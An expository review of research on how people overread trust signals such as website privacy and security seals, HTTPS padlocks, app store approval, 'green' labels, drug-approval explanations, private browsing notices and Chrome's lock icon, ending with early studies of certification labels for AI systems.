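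Edelman calls this adverse selection, meaning that the less trustworthy sites were the keenest to get the seal. TRUSTe's members may instead have run more complicated websites, which gave SiteAdvisor more to find fault with. When he compared only sites that had web forms or offered downloads, the difference was smaller but still statistically significant. It also remained after he adjusted for a site's popularity and whether its address ended in .com or .org. *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), a later version of the work, reports the same result.

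BBBOnline had three failures, where about seven would be expected at the ordinary rate. Chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in 14, so the seal's advantage over having no seal is uncertain. Edelman writes that the favourable result also holds among the more complicated sites, but the estimate he prints for them is negative, which may be a misprint. The difference between the two seals is harder to explain by chance (p ≈ 0.002 on a simple comparison).

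The difference between the two seals may come from how each company vetted applicants. BBBOnline required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which set its own requirements, and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. But BBBOnline's vetting was slow. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the privacy programme to new ones. BBBOnline also had a reliability seal with some 50,000 members. It examined these members less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy members.

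Edelman also recovered TRUSTe's old member lists from the Internet Archive. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 1.8 per cent of the 1,467 members in January 2000 did, as did 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4 per cent, probably because these lists include members outside the half-million popular sites. However, Edelman had only recent test results and applied them to every year. The trend therefore shows that the membership shifted towards sites that behaved badly when SiteAdvisor tested them. It would be misleading if many early members had behaved badly when they were listed but had improved by the time they were tested.

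### TRUSTe's defence

Edelman discloses in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's business was rating websites, so it stood to gain if people lost faith in other ratings. That is a reason to repeat the comparison with someone else's data, though that interest does not explain why the rival privacy seal came out well.

A more important limitation is that SiteAdvisor did not test what the seals certified. Neither certifying company restricted the software a site could offer, how much email it could send or where it could link. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and giving it a single email address produced 485 messages a week from many different senders. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it could do this and keep its seal. Edelman chose these tests because users seem to treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. He was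 therefore testing the inferred claim, which is the right way to find out whether overreading is dangerous but cannot show that TRUSTe failed to enforce its own rules.

Edelman cites earlier work by LaRose and Rifon that examined something closer to what the seals certify. They scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified ones. So a visitor who understood that the seal was about privacy could still have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

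TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous. It said that on average 12 per cent of applicants did not earn certification, and that every site that did had to change something first. It also said that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred on the side of calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe then responded to Edelman's criticism of four named sites. Two had left the programme, and a database error had put a third, FunWebProducts, on the member list although TRUSTe had never certified it. The fourth, Webhancer, made tracking software that Edelman had often seen installed without consent. Webhancer kept its seal, but TRUSTe said the company would have to submit the software to a separate certification programme.

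Harsh ratings alone would not explain the gap, because SiteAdvisor applied the same tests to sites with and without the seal. The database error is more relevant, because Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, found six near-identical sites from the same company on the list. If all seven were among the 50 failures, removing them would leave 43 failures among 917 sites, or 4.7 per cent, still almost twice the rate for sites without the seal.

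Edelman also pointed out that Maxmoolah had held its seal for at least 13 months and that its practices had been bad throughout. A comment posted on TRUSTe's behalf below its reply says that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. This suggests that TRUSTe's own monitoring had missed them or let them pass. By Edelman's count, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything as a result. TRUSTe said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, and gave the example of Gratis Internet, whose certification it ended before New York's attorney general sued the firm. But TRUSTe had cleared Gratis after an investigation in 2004, and the lawsuit revealed that Gratis had sold the details of 7.2 million users in breach of its privacy policy.

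### Checks that did not take place

The FTC's complaint against TRUSTe, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, alleges that TRUSTe failed to carry out annual reviews in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013, although its published rules said that every company with a seal was recertified each year. It also alleges that some members' privacy policies still described TRUSTe as a non-profit organisation years after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe had supplied that wording and recertified these members without making them correct it.

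The FTC announced in November 2014 that TRUSTe had agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the charges. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. It forbids the company from misrepresenting how or when it certifies anyone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), TRUSTe's chief executive regretted the failures but described them as isolated.

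In a statement quoted in PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), TRUSTe said the missed reviews were less than 10 per cent of those scheduled, which implies that more than 10,000 were scheduled. But "isolated" is a doubtful description, because the missed reviews all concerned companies with multi-year contracts. Most of these contracts ran for two years, and TRUSTe reviewed those companies every other year.

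Someone who knew TRUSTe's rules and took the seal to mean only that a site had passed a check within the past year could therefore have been wrong without overreading it. Interpreting a signal carefully does not protect people when the issuer has skipped the check. However, the case does not show that the sites TRUSTe failed to review were mishandling data.

### What security scans miss

A security seal more directly encourages people to infer safety, since the issuer has at least looked for weaknesses. *Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 paper by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, examined ten such seals, which cost website owners between $84 and $2,388 a year. It found 8,302 sites that used them, more than a third of which were shops.

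To test what the scans detected, researchers built an online shop with 12 deliberate flaws and obtained seals or free trials from eight of the ten seal companies. One flaw was a textbook SQL injection, which lets a visitor send commands to the shop's database. Others let an attacker run code in a customer's browser, and the shop also linked to a malicious program that most antivirus software recognises. The best scanner found five of 11 flaws, not counting the malicious program, which its company did not offer to look for. Two scanners found nothing, because they mainly checked which network connections the server accepted and whether certain files were present. Only four of the eight caught the SQL injection.

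Some of this reflects the limits of automatic scanning. Three well-known commercial scanners, which security testers use on their own clients' sites, found five or six of 11 flaws in the same shop. Van Goethem and colleagues suggest that seal companies may also set their scanners to avoid false alarms, even if that means missing real flaws. A tester can discard false alarms later, but a shop that has paid for a seal will object if it loses the seal because of one.

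The researchers then asked 1,000 sites with seals for permission to attack them, and nine agreed. They allowed one working day for each site and found severe flaws in seven. Four of the nine were shops, and in three of these the researchers could order products or services at any price they chose. Another shop had revealed a flaw before the testing began, when its contact form returned a database error because the researchers' request contained an apostrophe.

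Nine volunteers out of 1,000 may not be typical, and the researchers did not attack any unsealed sites for comparison. Severe problems in seven of the nine would be weak evidence against the seals if eight in nine unsealed sites were just as bad. In a larger comparison, the researchers paired 2,238 sealed sites with unsealed ones of the same kind and similar popularity, and looked for externally visible signs of careful or careless security. Most differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the table gives the three that were not.

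| Precaution | With seal | Without seal |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding login cookies from scripts on the page | 42.3% | 30.0% |
| Secret tokens that stop other sites from submitting a form in the user's name | 6.4% | 11.9% |
| Preventing other sites from displaying the page inside their own | 3.7% | 5.1% |

Sealed sites did better on one precaution and worse on two, so there is no sign that their owners took more care overall. These precautions are only indirect evidence of safety, since a site can lack all of them and never be broken into. Still, a customer who used a seal to choose between two similar shops would have gained little or nothing on these measures.

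Some seals did not show that a site had passed a scan for weaknesses. Nearly half of the 8,302 sites carried the Norton Secured seal, which stayed on display even after a scan had found weaknesses, so visitors could learn from it only that the site was a customer of the company. During the study, the maker of the second most common seal, McAfee SECURE, stopped requiring a scan for weaknesses and required only that a site be free of malicious software. Shoppers who knew only the earlier requirement would have overread the seal after the change.

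### How a seal can help an attacker

When a site failed a scan and did not fix the problem in time, seven of the ten companies replaced its seal with a blank image. An ordinary visitor could not distinguish the site from one that had never bought a seal, but an attacker could by examining the page's code.

Van Goethem and colleagues describe how such an attack would work. The attacker runs a program that visits every sealed site daily and reports when a seal turns blank, which suggests that the site has a known weakness. The attacker also buys the same seal for their own website and records the requests that the seal company's scanner sends to it. They then send the same requests to the vulnerable site to find the weakness. Fully scanning every site on the web would take far more work, since one scanner sent up to 180,000 requests to a single site.

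To see whether this was feasible, the researchers watched the seals for two months. The seal appeared or disappeared on 333 sites and was blank throughout on 189. Some of the sites' owners had probably stopped paying. But for three of the seal companies, the researchers could use further details to tell a lapsed customer from a failed scan, and they found 104 sites that were very likely vulnerable.

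This problem is hard to fix because withdrawing a seal from a vulnerable site alerts attackers, while leaving it in place means the seal certifies nothing. The researchers' best answer is that site owners should fix weaknesses before the seal disappears, which makes a short grace period useful. Companies that allowed no grace period may have thought they were being strict, but they left their customers more exposed.

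Thieves could also display any of the ten seals on a phishing page. A victim who clicked one would reach a genuine page on the seal company's site confirming that the real shop was secure. This trick fooled the careful participants who clicked the Verisign seal in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment. Two companies tried to prevent it by checking which site had requested the seal's image, but a thief could get around the check by telling the victim's browser not to send that information.

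A dishonest owner can also deceive the scanner. The scans came from recognisable network addresses, so the researchers could send the scanners to a harmless page while ordinary visitors got the flawed shop. This took two lines in the server's settings and worked against every seal company they tested. Seal companies could make this harder by occasionally scanning from addresses that nobody could trace to them.

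### Padlocks on phishing sites

Phishers have less need to borrow a padlock because they can get a real one for their own sites. APWG (2018) reported that 25 per cent of phishing sites used HTTPS in the third quarter of 2017. The share was 35 per cent in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* for the second quarter of 2018, almost three quarters in the report for the fourth quarter of 2019, and 83 per cent in the report for the first quarter of 2021. The 2021 report said that the long rise had stalled. These figures come from PhishLabs, a company that sells protection against phishing.

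For a time, the padlock may even have been weak evidence of phishing. Global Security Mag's *APWG Report* says that 80 per cent of phishing sites had encryption in the third quarter of 2020, compared with 66.8 per cent of all websites. But "all websites" includes many that almost nobody visits. Encryption was probably more common among the sites people used, so the comparison may not reflect the choices real users faced.

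In *PhiShark2026*, university researchers Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) have since collected data on phishing sites and other sites in the same way. They scanned 33,387 phishing pages between April and August 2026, mostly from a public list of reported phishing sites. For comparison, they used 34,115 pages chosen at random from a list of ten million prominent domains, after removing any that two security services had flagged. They obtained an encryption certificate for 95.4 per cent of the phishing pages and 98.6 per cent of the others.

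With shares this close, a padlock is almost no evidence that a site is honest. Suppose one in 100 pages a person opens is a phishing page. If a page has a certificate, the chance that it is phishing falls from 1 to 0.97 per cent, but if it has none, the chance rises to 3.2 per cent. So a missing certificate is a mild warning, which fits Chrome's decision to flag unencrypted pages.

Even the warning may be weaker than it looks, because the figures are an imperfect measure of how often victims see a padlock. The researchers recorded whether their software could retrieve a certificate, and it may have failed on some phishing pages because thieves had already taken them down. A certificate also does not guarantee that the link a victim clicked used HTTPS.

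Certificates are so common partly because of free hosting services. About 45 per cent of the phishing pages were on such services, which commonly supply encryption for every page they host. A thief may therefore get a padlock without applying for a certificate.

A domain's age separates phishing sites from ordinary ones far better. Among sites that did not use free hosting and had a recorded creation date, 91.5 per cent of the ordinary domains were more than five years old, while 21 per cent of the phishing domains had existed for a week or less. Browsers and security software could use age as one clue among several, but it can't settle the question alone, because honest businesses also register new domains and thieves sometimes take over old ones.

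### Approved apps

The results for seals and padlocks don't show whether approved apps are safer. Websites can do business without a seal, but apps must pass review to enter the store, so the natural comparison is with apps that people install from elsewhere. Three kinds of figures might seem to measure the difference in safety, but they can easily mislead.

The number of apps that a store rejects doesn't measure the store's safety, which depends on the apps that passed review and reached users. A high number may mean that the reviewers are strict, or that they receive a great many bad apps.

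The number of harmful apps later found in a store is more relevant, but it depends on how hard anyone looked and how many apps people install. Suppose people install 900 million apps from an official store, of which 0.1 per cent are harmful, and 100 million from other sources, of which 0.5 per cent are harmful. The official store then accounts for 900,000 of the 1.4 million harmful installations, even though each installation from it is one-fifth as likely to be harmful. Users would be right to believe that the store was safer than the alternatives, but they would be overreading its approval if they believed that every app in it was safe. A news report about a malicious app that passed review would disprove only the second belief.

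The third comes from comparing an app's privacy label with its behaviour. Developers fill in these labels themselves in both Apple's and Google's stores, so a label is little more than the developer's own declaration. An auditor can run the app, record the data it sends and look for anything the label omits, such as the user's location. The label may be wrong even if the auditor finds no omissions, because the app might send more after the user logs in, or the developer might pass data on from its own servers, where the auditor can't see it. Such audits therefore tend to underestimate how many labels are inaccurate.

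App review can fail in the same way as the seal companies' scans did. A developer who can recognise the reviewers' devices can make an app behave well on them and badly on other devices.

### From unsafe sites to harmed users

The website tests did not record what visitors believed, so they cannot show how many people a seal misled. Suppose 1,000 people gave an address to a site like Maxmoolah. If 900 overlooked the seal and 50 understood it, only the other 50 could have been harmed by overreading it, and some of those would have signed up anyway.

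The tests also counted sites instead of visits. eBay displayed TRUSTe's seal on its registration page, and Edelman's table gives it the same weight as a site that few people use. Someone who saw the seal mainly on large, well-run sites faced a risk below 5.4 per cent. Visits to phishing pages are skewed differently, because people usually reach them through a message from a thief.

A comparison at one moment also cannot show how a seal changes the sites that obtain it. TRUSTe said that every applicant had to improve something. If so, the seal could have made each member a little better while attracting sites that were worse than average to begin with. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to test the same sites before and after certification.

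Website owners could supply some of the missing evidence. As Edelman notes, a firm can show a seal to a random half of its visitors and count how many more of them register or buy than visitors who don't see it. If researchers did this on sites that had failed an independent safety test, they would learn how many people the seal had led into a bad decision.

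## Tests of rewording, grading and removing the signal

When people overread a signal, its issuer can name what it checked, explain the limits of the check, replace a simple pass with a grade, or withdraw the signal. In large experiments, naming what was checked and adding a short explanation each helped, although many people still read the signal too broadly. Disclaimers and longer reports have usually worked poorly. Google has removed the padlock from Chrome, but the published results give little evidence on whether Chrome users are safer.

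### Naming the attribute

Words such as "green" and "eco-friendly" suggest approval without saying what anyone approved. The FTC's *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2010) describe a 2009 study of what Americans infer from them. The 3,777 participants came from an internet panel and roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each answered questions about two randomly chosen pairings of a product (wrapping paper, a laundry basket or kitchen flooring) with a label. Some labels had only a general word, such as "green". Some added a specific attribute, as in "green - made with recycled materials", and others gave only the attribute. Participants said whether the label suggested any of seven benefits, such as the product being recyclable or non-toxic.

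The researchers also tested a control label, "new and improved", which makes no environmental claim. Some people will call almost any product recyclable, and the control measures how many. Suppose 65 per cent said a "green" laundry basket was recyclable and 10 per cent said the same of a "new and improved" one. The word "green" would then account for 55 percentage points. The FTC subtracted the control results in this way, so the figures below estimate what the environmental wording added.

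| Label | Inferred an unstated benefit (average) | Inferred no negative impact on the environment |
|---|---|---|
| "Green" alone | 52% | 27% |
| "Eco-friendly" alone | 49% | 27% |
| "Green" with a specific attribute | 30% | 16% |
| "Eco-friendly" with a specific attribute | 32% | 17% |
| Specific attribute alone | 23% | 10% |

From "green" alone, 61 per cent of people inferred that the product was made from recycled materials, and 40 per cent made the least common inference, that it was compostable. Adding a specific attribute reduced such inferences to an average of 31 per cent across the two general words, which is still about three fifths of the original level. These averages are for individual benefits, so the share of people who inferred at least one unstated benefit was probably higher.

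The FTC stressed that a general word such as "green" did little harm once a label qualified it, since the qualified labels led only eight percentage points more people to infer other benefits than the specific attribute alone did. The gap is small partly because people also read a good deal into the specific attributes. "Made with renewable materials", which has no general word, led 30 per cent to infer other benefits. A company that wants to avoid overreading would still do better to drop "green", because that would remove about a quarter of the inferences that remain after qualification.

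Some of these inferences may be sensible, because products with recycled content may often be recyclable too. The belief that a product has no negative impact is harder to defend because, as the FTC points out, every product has some. However, participants did not all understand the question about negative impact in the same way.

The FTC's participants gave similar answers whether or not they cared about the environment, but in the organic cookie experiment the label had more effect on students with strong environmental attitudes. The FTC's participants were saying what a label suggested, which may depend less on their own attitudes than a rating of the product does.

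The study probably overstates how well qualifiers work in shops. Participants read the whole label as part of the question, so they could hardly miss the second half of "green - made with recycled materials". On a real package, "green" may be printed large and the rest small.

Some organisations wanted the FTC to rule out general claims even when qualified, as an international standard on environmental labels does. A network within the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the example "Eco-safe because of low-VOC content", which refers to volatile organic compounds that pollute the air. The phrase names the attribute accurately, but it also implies that this attribute matters most to the product's overall effect on the environment. The FTC kept qualified claims but acknowledged a related danger. A maker might ship recycled material from so far away that the extra energy outweighs the benefit.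 The label "Green - now contains 70 percent recycled content" would then state the content correctly but wrongly suggest that the product was better for the environment overall. The study did not test whether people draw that conclusion, and the FTC asked the public for evidence on it.

### Explaining what is missing

A qualifier states what the issuer checked, and an explanation can add why it matters what the issuer did not check. Schwartz and Woloshin tested such explanations in 2011 with 2,944 American adults, according to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*. Participants chose between two cholesterol drugs. The FDA had approved one because it lowered cholesterol and the other because it reduced heart attacks. Some participants, chosen at random, read a short explanation that a change in a measurement such as cholesterol does not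 always improve health. Others read the same explanation with advice to ask for a drug shown to reduce heart attacks, and a control group read no explanation.

In the control group, 59 per cent chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 71 per cent in each of the other groups. The participants also chose between a new heartburn drug and one approved eight years earlier. Explaining that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe raised the share choosing the older drug from 34 to 53 per cent, again with or without advice. In both cases, the explanation changed the decisions of about 29 per cent of the people who would otherwise have chosen the less well-tested drug.

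The advice made no difference, so people evidently drew the practical conclusion themselves once they had the missing fact. But the test was easy, because the explanation concerned the main difference between the two drugs and participants chose soon after reading it. The older heartburn drug was also not certain to be better, since a new drug may turn out to be safer. These results concern choices, so they do not show that anyone revised a belief about FDA approval. A participant could choose the better cholesterol drug and still think that the FDA approves only extremely effective drugs.

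Explanations have done less well in web browsers. Private browsing mode stops a browser from recording visited pages on the user's device, but it does not hide those visits from the websites, an employer or an internet provider. Browsers display an explanation whenever someone opens a private window. In *Your Secrets Are Safe*, Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested 12 of these explanations on 460 people, presenting them as text from an invented browser. A thirteenth text, used as a control, said only that the mode "protects your privacy and keeps you safe". Participants then predicted what would happen in 20 situations.

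Only two texts, the old and new versions from Chrome's desktop browser, led to significantly more correct answers than the vague one. In slides about the study, Wu and colleagues report that 56.3 per cent of participants across all the groups thought a search company could not connect their private searches to them even when they were logged in to an account. Two in five thought nobody could estimate their location, and 27.1 per cent thought the mode changed their protection against viruses.

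Participants were much better informed about effects they could see. Almost all knew that downloaded files remained on the computer (99.3 per cent) and that visited pages did not appear in the history menu (94.8 per cent). People who use private browsing can observe both, but they never see their internet provider's records. Similarly, someone relying on the padlock cannot see whether anyone tried to intercept a password.

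Chrome's two successful texts both told users that websites, employers and internet providers could still see their activity. The newer one did so in a list, and University of Chicago's *Browser Info Doesn't Clear Up Privacy Mode Myths, Finds UChicago CS Research* reports that two of the researchers favoured separate lists of what the mode does and does not do. The older text used ordinary sentences, so lists can't be essential. Naming the observers may not be enough, because the desktop text from Brave, another browser, named the same three and did not measurably improve on the control. However, each text had only about 35 readers, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

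A reassuring heading can also counteract the text below it. Firefox told users that private browsing did not make them anonymous, but it put this warning under the heading "private browsing with tracking protection". Wu and colleagues think that phrases such as "tracking protection" contributed to misconceptions. Opera's mobile browser used the heading "your secrets are safe", followed by a single sentence about browsing history.

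Abu-Salma and Livshits (2018), in *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode*, asked 25 people in Britain to criticise the explanations of private browsing in Brave, Firefox and Chrome and design better ones. They concluded that none of the three conveyed the mode's main purpose, which is to leave no trace for someone who later gets access to the device. Participants complained that the texts did not say where the browser deleted information from, or when. All the participants who used private browsing did so while logged in to a personal account, and wrongly believed that closing the window would erase their history. Chrome's wording did better than an empty promise, but this does not mean it explained the mode well.

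*You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (McCall, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a computer that keep other software from reading or altering the data inside. Across two surveys, 966 people read explanations and answered true/false questions. The first survey compared 12 explanations, each combining an opening sentence, technical or plain language, and sometimes a sentence about a specific threat that the technology prevents. The plain explanations that named a threat improved understanding most.

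Participants generally answered correctly when the text contained the answer but struggled when they had to infer it. An explanation that covers only what a technology prevents may therefore leave people unsure or wrong about what it doesn't prevent. If users need to know that the padlock is no assurance about a site's owner, the text probably has to state this explicitly.

The explanations had little effect on whether people felt safe or were willing to use the technology. This might encourage issuers, since a clearer explanation need not drive users away, but better understanding may also not change what people do. An earlier study found that people who understood these protected areas were more comfortable sharing data. McCall and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the two studies measured comfort, and partly to the fact that the technology does not address every privacy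 concern. Another possible reason is that people who already trust technology learn more about it, which would link understanding to comfort even if explanations had no effect.

Explanations can also create new misreadings. McCall and colleagues cite an experiment by Akgul and others in which short texts improved people's understanding of encryption but may have led them to slightly overestimate what it can do.

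### Disclaimers, grades and longer reports

In the United States, a dietary supplement label with a claim such as "Supports Heart Health" must also carry a disclaimer that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product is not intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any disease. Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Health Affairs* in 2015 and stated their conclusion in the title, *Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues*.

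The disclaimer's wording may be part of the problem. Shoppers learn from it which agency has not checked the claim, but not how good the evidence is. Reading it could correct the quarter of Americans who think the FDA approves supplements. Others learn only that the claim might be true or false, which they could have guessed.

A grade can give more information than a pass or a disclaimer. In 2003 the FDA began ranking the evidence behind health claims on food from A to D, with standard phrases for the weaker ranks. Two years later, the International Food Information Council, an industry-funded group, and Derby and Levy at the FDA each tested such phrases on consumers against a report card that showed the letter. Readers had trouble using the phrases to tell the ranks apart and did better with the letters. But in the Council's research, the letter also influenced how people viewed the product's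 quality and safety, although it graded only the science behind one claim. A grade can therefore correct misjudgments about the strength of the evidence while encouraging a halo effect. Stating beside the letter what it grades might help, as it did with "green", but that would need its own test.

More levels also give people more to learn. Chrome once used a yellow triangle to mark encrypted pages with minor faults, such as an image sent without encryption, which made them look worse than pages with no encryption. Garron and Palmer (2015), in *Simplifying the Page Security Icon in Chrome*, announced that these pages would instead get the same neutral icon as unencrypted ones. Their two reasons were that users would have fewer security states to learn and that the neutral icon better represented how such a page compared with an unencrypted one.

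Company auditors have tried the opposite approach of saying much more. An auditor's report gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fairly stated, based on tests of a sample of records. Readers often expect more, such as a search for every fraud, and accountants call this difference the expectation gap. Standard setters added paragraphs to the report explaining what an audit involves and which duties belong to the company's managers. In 2012, Gold, Gronewold and Pott compared the longer report with the bare opinion in an experiment with German auditors and users of accounts. The added paragraphs did not narrow the gap in how the two groups saw the auditor's responsibilities.

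In an earlier British experiment, Hatherly, Innes and Brown (1991) found that a longer audit report changed readers' views, including their views on some matters that the new text did not address. Readers seem to have formed a better general impression of the audit. If so, the added text partly strengthened the signal that a qualifier is meant to limit.

### How Chrome gave up the padlock

Before removing the padlock, Google tried to improve it. In 2015, Felt, Reeder and colleagues, in *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators*, asked 733 Chrome users what the green lock meant just after they had visited an encrypted site. About 40 per cent mentioned the connection, and only about 3 per cent wrongly said the lock meant the site was trustworthy. These respondents were unpaid volunteers, many from technology websites, and they answered in their own words, which probably explains why they seem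 much better informed than the people in von Zezschwitz and colleagues' later survey, who ticked meanings in a list. More than a third gave vague answers such as "security", so some of them may also have thought the lock covered more than the connection.

The researchers then tested 40 icons, made from eight shapes in five colours, on 1,000 people. The lock and the shield worked about equally well as signs of a secure connection. Google kept the lock because many users had already learned to look for it. More than ten years earlier, Whalen and Inkpen had warned that replacing it might disorient people.

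In another test, 6,462 Americans each saw one of three icons with one of seven words or phrases beside it, about 300 people per combination. They said how safe they would feel on the site and what they would do. They also ticked which of four things someone might do there: install malware, alter the page, cause a technical bug, or steal what they read and typed. The table shows the results for the green lock with five of the seven words or phrases.

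| Word | Felt at least somewhat safe | Ticked none of the four threats | Thought malware possible | Would browse normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 69% | 65% | 15% | 41% |
| https | 68% | 64% | 15% | 51% |
| Encrypted | 65% | 56% | 22% | 33% |
| Safe | 64% | 54% | 24% | 37% |
| Private | 60% | 51% | 24% | 25% |

Felt and colleagues chose "Secure", which reassured people about as well as "https" and was less technical. They wanted users to tell encrypted connections from unencrypted ones, and said they did not intend HTTPS as a defence against phishing, so it was reasonable to look for reassurance. But the test also favoured one of the words that people overread most. An encrypted site can still try to install malware, so the 65 per cent who saw no threat beside "Secure" had inferred more than the lock certifies.

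"Encrypted", the most exact of the plain words, lowered that figure by nine points. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 50, although one could make many such comparisons from the table. But people don't seem to have understood the word better. With "Encrypted", slightly more of them thought that someone could alter the page (16 per cent, against 13) or steal what they typed (15 per cent, against 12), although encryption helps to prevent both. More people also felt "not at all safe" (23 per cent, against 12). The unfamiliar word may have made them uneasy. The researchers did not test a lock with no word beside it, so we cannot tell whether any of the words was better than none.

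Chrome adopted the lock with the word "Secure" in 2016. In 2018, according to Search Engine Journal, Google began to play down the lock and proposed removing the green word. In 2021, Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark announced a trial of a neutral icon, partly because few people understood the lock.

The Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) explained why Chrome was removing the icon. The 2016 redesign had not corrected the misunderstanding, and nearly all phishing sites now displayed the lock. Encryption had also become so common that users learned little from a special sign for it. In 2013, 14 per cent of the million most popular sites supported encryption, but by 2023 it covered more than 95 per cent of the pages that Chrome loaded on Windows. Google chose the tune icon as the replacement because it did not imply that a site was trustworthy and was more obviously clickable.

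The argument against removing the lock was that people had spent years learning to look for it. Ghacks' *Google may replace the HTTPS lock icon in Chrome with a down-arrow* (2021) predicted a lot of confusion at first, especially on financial, medical and government sites. But it also suggested that the advice to look for the lock might have caused some of the misunderstanding.

In Google's trial, users expressed no confusion and opened the panel of site controls more often. That is some evidence against the prediction, but neither result shows that people overread less. Opening the panel may not mean much, as Thompson and colleagues' experiment with company names suggested.

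The best evidence on overreading comes from the survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, in which fewer people would continue with an order when they saw the tune icon than the padlock. But some of that caution may fade once users are used to Chrome without a padlock. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison now, with a fraudulent shop, to find out whether the new icon protects anyone.

Removing the icon also leaves other padlocks in place. Chrome still displays one inside the panel, where it marks only the connection information. Other browsers still use padlocks, and any website can put a picture of one on its own page. Someone who is used to looking for the browser's padlock might start to rely on the website's instead.

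Chrome could remove the padlock with little loss of accurate information because it still marks unencrypted pages as not secure. Warning about the exceptions works only when nearly everything passes. If Chrome had switched to warnings in 2013, it would have flagged most of the web, and users would soon have learned to ignore the warnings. An issuer whose mark appears on a small minority of products cannot copy this solution.

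Another way to close the gap is to make the signal respond to more of what people think it covers. Felt and colleagues noticed that in most browsers, a user who clicked past a warning about a malicious site would then see a neutral or positive icon. Microsoft's Edge displayed a negative one, and they recommended that other browsers do the same. With this change, the padlock could still appear on a site whose fraud nobody had discovered, but it would no longer reassure people about sites the browser had already identified as dangerous.

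### Which remedies have the best evidence

The tests measured different things, so their results are not strictly comparable. To put the main results in a common form, the table shows the share of unwanted answers that each change removed.

| Change | Unwanted answer | Before | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "green" with the specific attribute | Inferred an unstated benefit | 52% | 23% | 56% |
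| Keep "green" and add the attribute | Inferred an unstated benefit | 52% | 30% | 42% |
| Explain that lower cholesterol may not mean better health | Chose the less well-tested cholesterol drug | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| Explain that the safety of new drugs takes time to establish | Chose the newer heartburn drug | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| Replace "Secure" with "Encrypted" | Saw no threat on the site | 65% | 56% | 14% |

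Naming the attribute has the strongest support, and it works better without a general word in front. Adding a short explanation has the next strongest support. Its measured effect is smaller, but it was tested on people's choices, which are harder to change than their answers about what a label suggests. Schwartz and Woloshin also found nearly the same result for two different explanations. The browser test suggests that an exact word helps only if people know what it means.

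Letter grades rank lower because, although they conveyed the strength of the evidence, they also created a halo effect. Removing the signal is hard to rank. People can't misread an icon they no longer see, but the effect of removal on fraud is unknown, and few issuers could replace their mark with a warning as Chrome did.

The texts that failed were the supplement disclaimer, the longer auditor's report and most of the explanations of private browsing. Google concluded that adding "Secure" to the padlock had not worked either. Most of these texts were accurate, but they described a procedure or put the limits under a reassuring heading, and left readers to work out the implications. The explanations that changed people's choice of drug gave them one fact that was directly relevant to the decision. This pattern appears across a few studies, but no experiment has isolated it. Brave's text does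 not fit the pattern, because it told people plainly who could still see them and had no detectable effect.

Even the successful remedies may wear off. The experiments on "green" labels, drugs and private browsing each tested people once, shortly after they read the words. A browser user may see the same qualifier thousands of times, and could stop reading it while still trusting the icon beside it. Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies*, screened more than 3,400 search results, kept 97 publications and found too little research that followed people over time. They also report that readers want technical detail as a sign of credibility but struggle to understand it, which is a dilemma for anyone writing a qualifier.

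## Experiments with AI certification labels and disclaimers

Since 2023, researchers have tested labels, seals and disclaimers for AI systems on several thousand people. Most labels increased trust in the system, and explicit warnings reduced it a little. But few researchers asked participants what they thought the label meant, and many of the systems were imaginary, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether participants overread the labels.

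### A label for digital trust

The first of these studies, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), used the Digital Trust Label, an existing mark from a Swiss foundation. To get the label, a digital service must pass an audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The label does not measure how often an AI system is right.

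In a survey, 302 Swiss adults each chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or screening job applicants, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. After learning about a certification label, they rated both uses again, imagining that the AI had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

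Some of this increase may have come from the survey itself. Between the two ratings, participants answered several questions about the label, including whether it would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. No comparison group rated the AI twice without hearing about the label. The foundation that owns the label also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the survey, although the researchers state that only independent researchers designed and analysed it.

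A single rating of trust cannot show whether participants overread the label. They trusted an AI more to diagnose illness after learning of an audit that gave them no accuracy figures. They may have expected better diagnoses, which would be overreading. But some may have feared that the AI would leak their medical records, and an audit of data protection gave them a good reason to trust it more.

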